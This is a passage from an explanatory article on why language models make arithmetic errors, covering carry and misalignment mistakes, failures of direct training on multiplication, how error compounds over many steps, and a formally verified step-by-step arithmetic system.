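Bie and colleagues define a close-carry error as one where the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, or where that digit is one too low and the column adds up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of this type. These mistakes usually left the rest of the answer almost intact.

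Errors that made most of the digits wrong came mainly from misalignment, in which the model shifts one number relative to the other. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this type, which is unrelated to carry boundaries. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three and every token was full. Close carries and misalignment together explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

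Long carry chains are not always hard, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model. They correctly answered 96.8% to 100% of sums in which a carry ran through every column. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggest a long carry chain but do not form one. If a noisy carry potential were the only source of error, the models should struggle with both kinds of sum, so they may have learned to recognize regular rows of nines.

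An adder that an AI agent wrote directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models fits the prediction better. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that all ten versions were right on all 3,000 random test sums of up to 30 digits. But each version has a limited carry window, so a row of 5 to 8 columns that each add up to 9 can make it fail. A random set of 3,000 test sums contains, on average, only about 0.3 sums with five such columns in a row, so the test was unlikely to reveal the flaw.

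Multiplication errors follow another pattern. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 products of numbers with up to four digits, without letting them write out steps. The noise model of Wen and colleagues predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit products less accurately than a constant would. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% by chance. The two pentagons that Bai and colleagues found suggest how this could happen. If a network keeps the parity of 7 but loses the remainder on division by 5, it outputs 1, 3, 5 or 9. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models.

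### Why direct training on multiplication fails

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, units first. Fewer than 1% of the answers were entirely right, whether the transformer had two layers and four attention heads or twelve layers and eight heads. About 81% of the individual digits were correct. During training, accuracy rose first on the outermost digits, but it never rose enough on the four middle digits, from the thousands to the millions.

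Those digits depend on many products at once. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting with 0. The running sum for column k is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},$$

where r is the carry from the previous column. As in addition, the last digit of the running sum goes into the answer and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. The carry brings in earlier columns, so digit k depends on every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j at most k.

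To test whether the network used these products, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each output digit. In the failed network, changing earlier digits did not properly affect the scores for the middle digits that depend on them. A simple linear readout also recovered the running sum much less accurately from this network than from a successful one.

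The successful network had the same two layers and four heads. Its training examples at first included intermediate results, and each round of training removed a few more of these tokens until only the question and answer remained. It got every test product right. Its first layer stores products of digit pairs at different positions, and its second layer collects the products used to compute each answer digit.

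A more direct remedy trains two attention heads to also predict the running sum at each answer digit. With this second training target, the two-layer transformer reached 99% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps.

The same architecture succeeds with other weights, so the failure lies in training, not in what the network can represent. This agrees with the constant-depth constructions for multiplication. The failure is also not universal, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter language model that leveled off at 95% after direct training.

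### How reliability falls with the number of steps

Writing out the steps breaks a calculation with a long dependence on earlier digits into problems of limited size, such as multiplying two digits and adding a carry, but each step has to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) finds that very small models learn the partial products of a multiplication but fail when they must sum as many as nine of them at once. Models can also make mistakes when adding only two. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B calculates 62 × 79 and writes the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gives their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

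If each of N steps fails independently with probability p, and the model never corrects a slip, the whole calculation is right with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries. The number a model got right before its first error often followed the predicted distribution, although several models were more reliable at the last close carry.

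For long multiplication, N grows with the square of the number of digits. In Mohsenvand's layout, if the first number has n digits, each digit of the second number takes 2n + 4 steps. These are a multiplication and an addition for each of n + 1 columns, plus two closing steps. Multiplying two n-digit numbers therefore takes 2n² + 4n steps, or 96 for six digits.

| Chance of a slip per step | 6 digits (96 steps) | 20 digits (880 steps) | 100 digits (20,400 steps) |
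|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 41% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 92% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

To get 95% of 20-digit products right, a model can make at most about one error per 17,000 steps. For 100-digit products, the limit is about one per 400,000.

The October results give a rough estimate of how accurately GPT-6.1 Sol multiplies. It got three of 100 sums wrong, and the sums had 28,800 columns in total, so it made one error for every 9,600 columns. If each step in a multiplication were as reliable as a column of addition, the model would get about 91% of 20-digit products right, which is consistent with its score of 20 out of 20, but only about 12% of 100-digit products. It could do better if it checked its work, and would do worse if it ran out of tokens.

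Repeating the calculation helps only if the errors are random. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives models up to 32 attempts at each problem. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, the model R1-14B was right on 14% of first attempts. If every attempt at every problem had this chance of success, 32 attempts would solve 99% of the problems. The model solved 84%, so some problems are much harder for it than others, and repetition may not help with those.

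### Checking every possible step

Each written step is a small problem, but the model usually reads it together with all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proves that when it does, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. The counterexample combines a correct lookup table with one attention head that raises the score of a wrong answer as the number of earlier steps grows. For any test length, one can set this head so that the wrong answer outscores the right one only in longer calculations.

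The guarantee is possible if the model does not receive the earlier steps. In Mohsenvand's system, Qwen3.5-0.8B receives only the name of an operation and a picture of three cells from a sheet of written arithmetic. It outputs the next digit, any carry and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these on the sheet and gives the model a picture of the next three cells. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots together need only 2,446 different views.

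Mohsenvand proved in the proof assistant Lean that a model that is right on all of these views is right on numbers of every length, provided that the program moves through the sheet correctly. The original Qwen model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views. After training on them, it passed them all and solved all 220 problems in the comparison with the larger models.

The smallest margin on any view was 3.02, so the answers stay the same if rounding changes each score by less than 1.51. This margin does not shrink as the numbers grow, unlike a transformer's margins as its prompt gets longer. But it depends on the number format. In an earlier version of the system, storing the weights with 4 bits changed some margins from 9.4 to −8.9, which turned right answers into wrong ones. Mohsenvand therefore checks all the views on the device that runs the model, which takes 3.5 minutes on a laptop.
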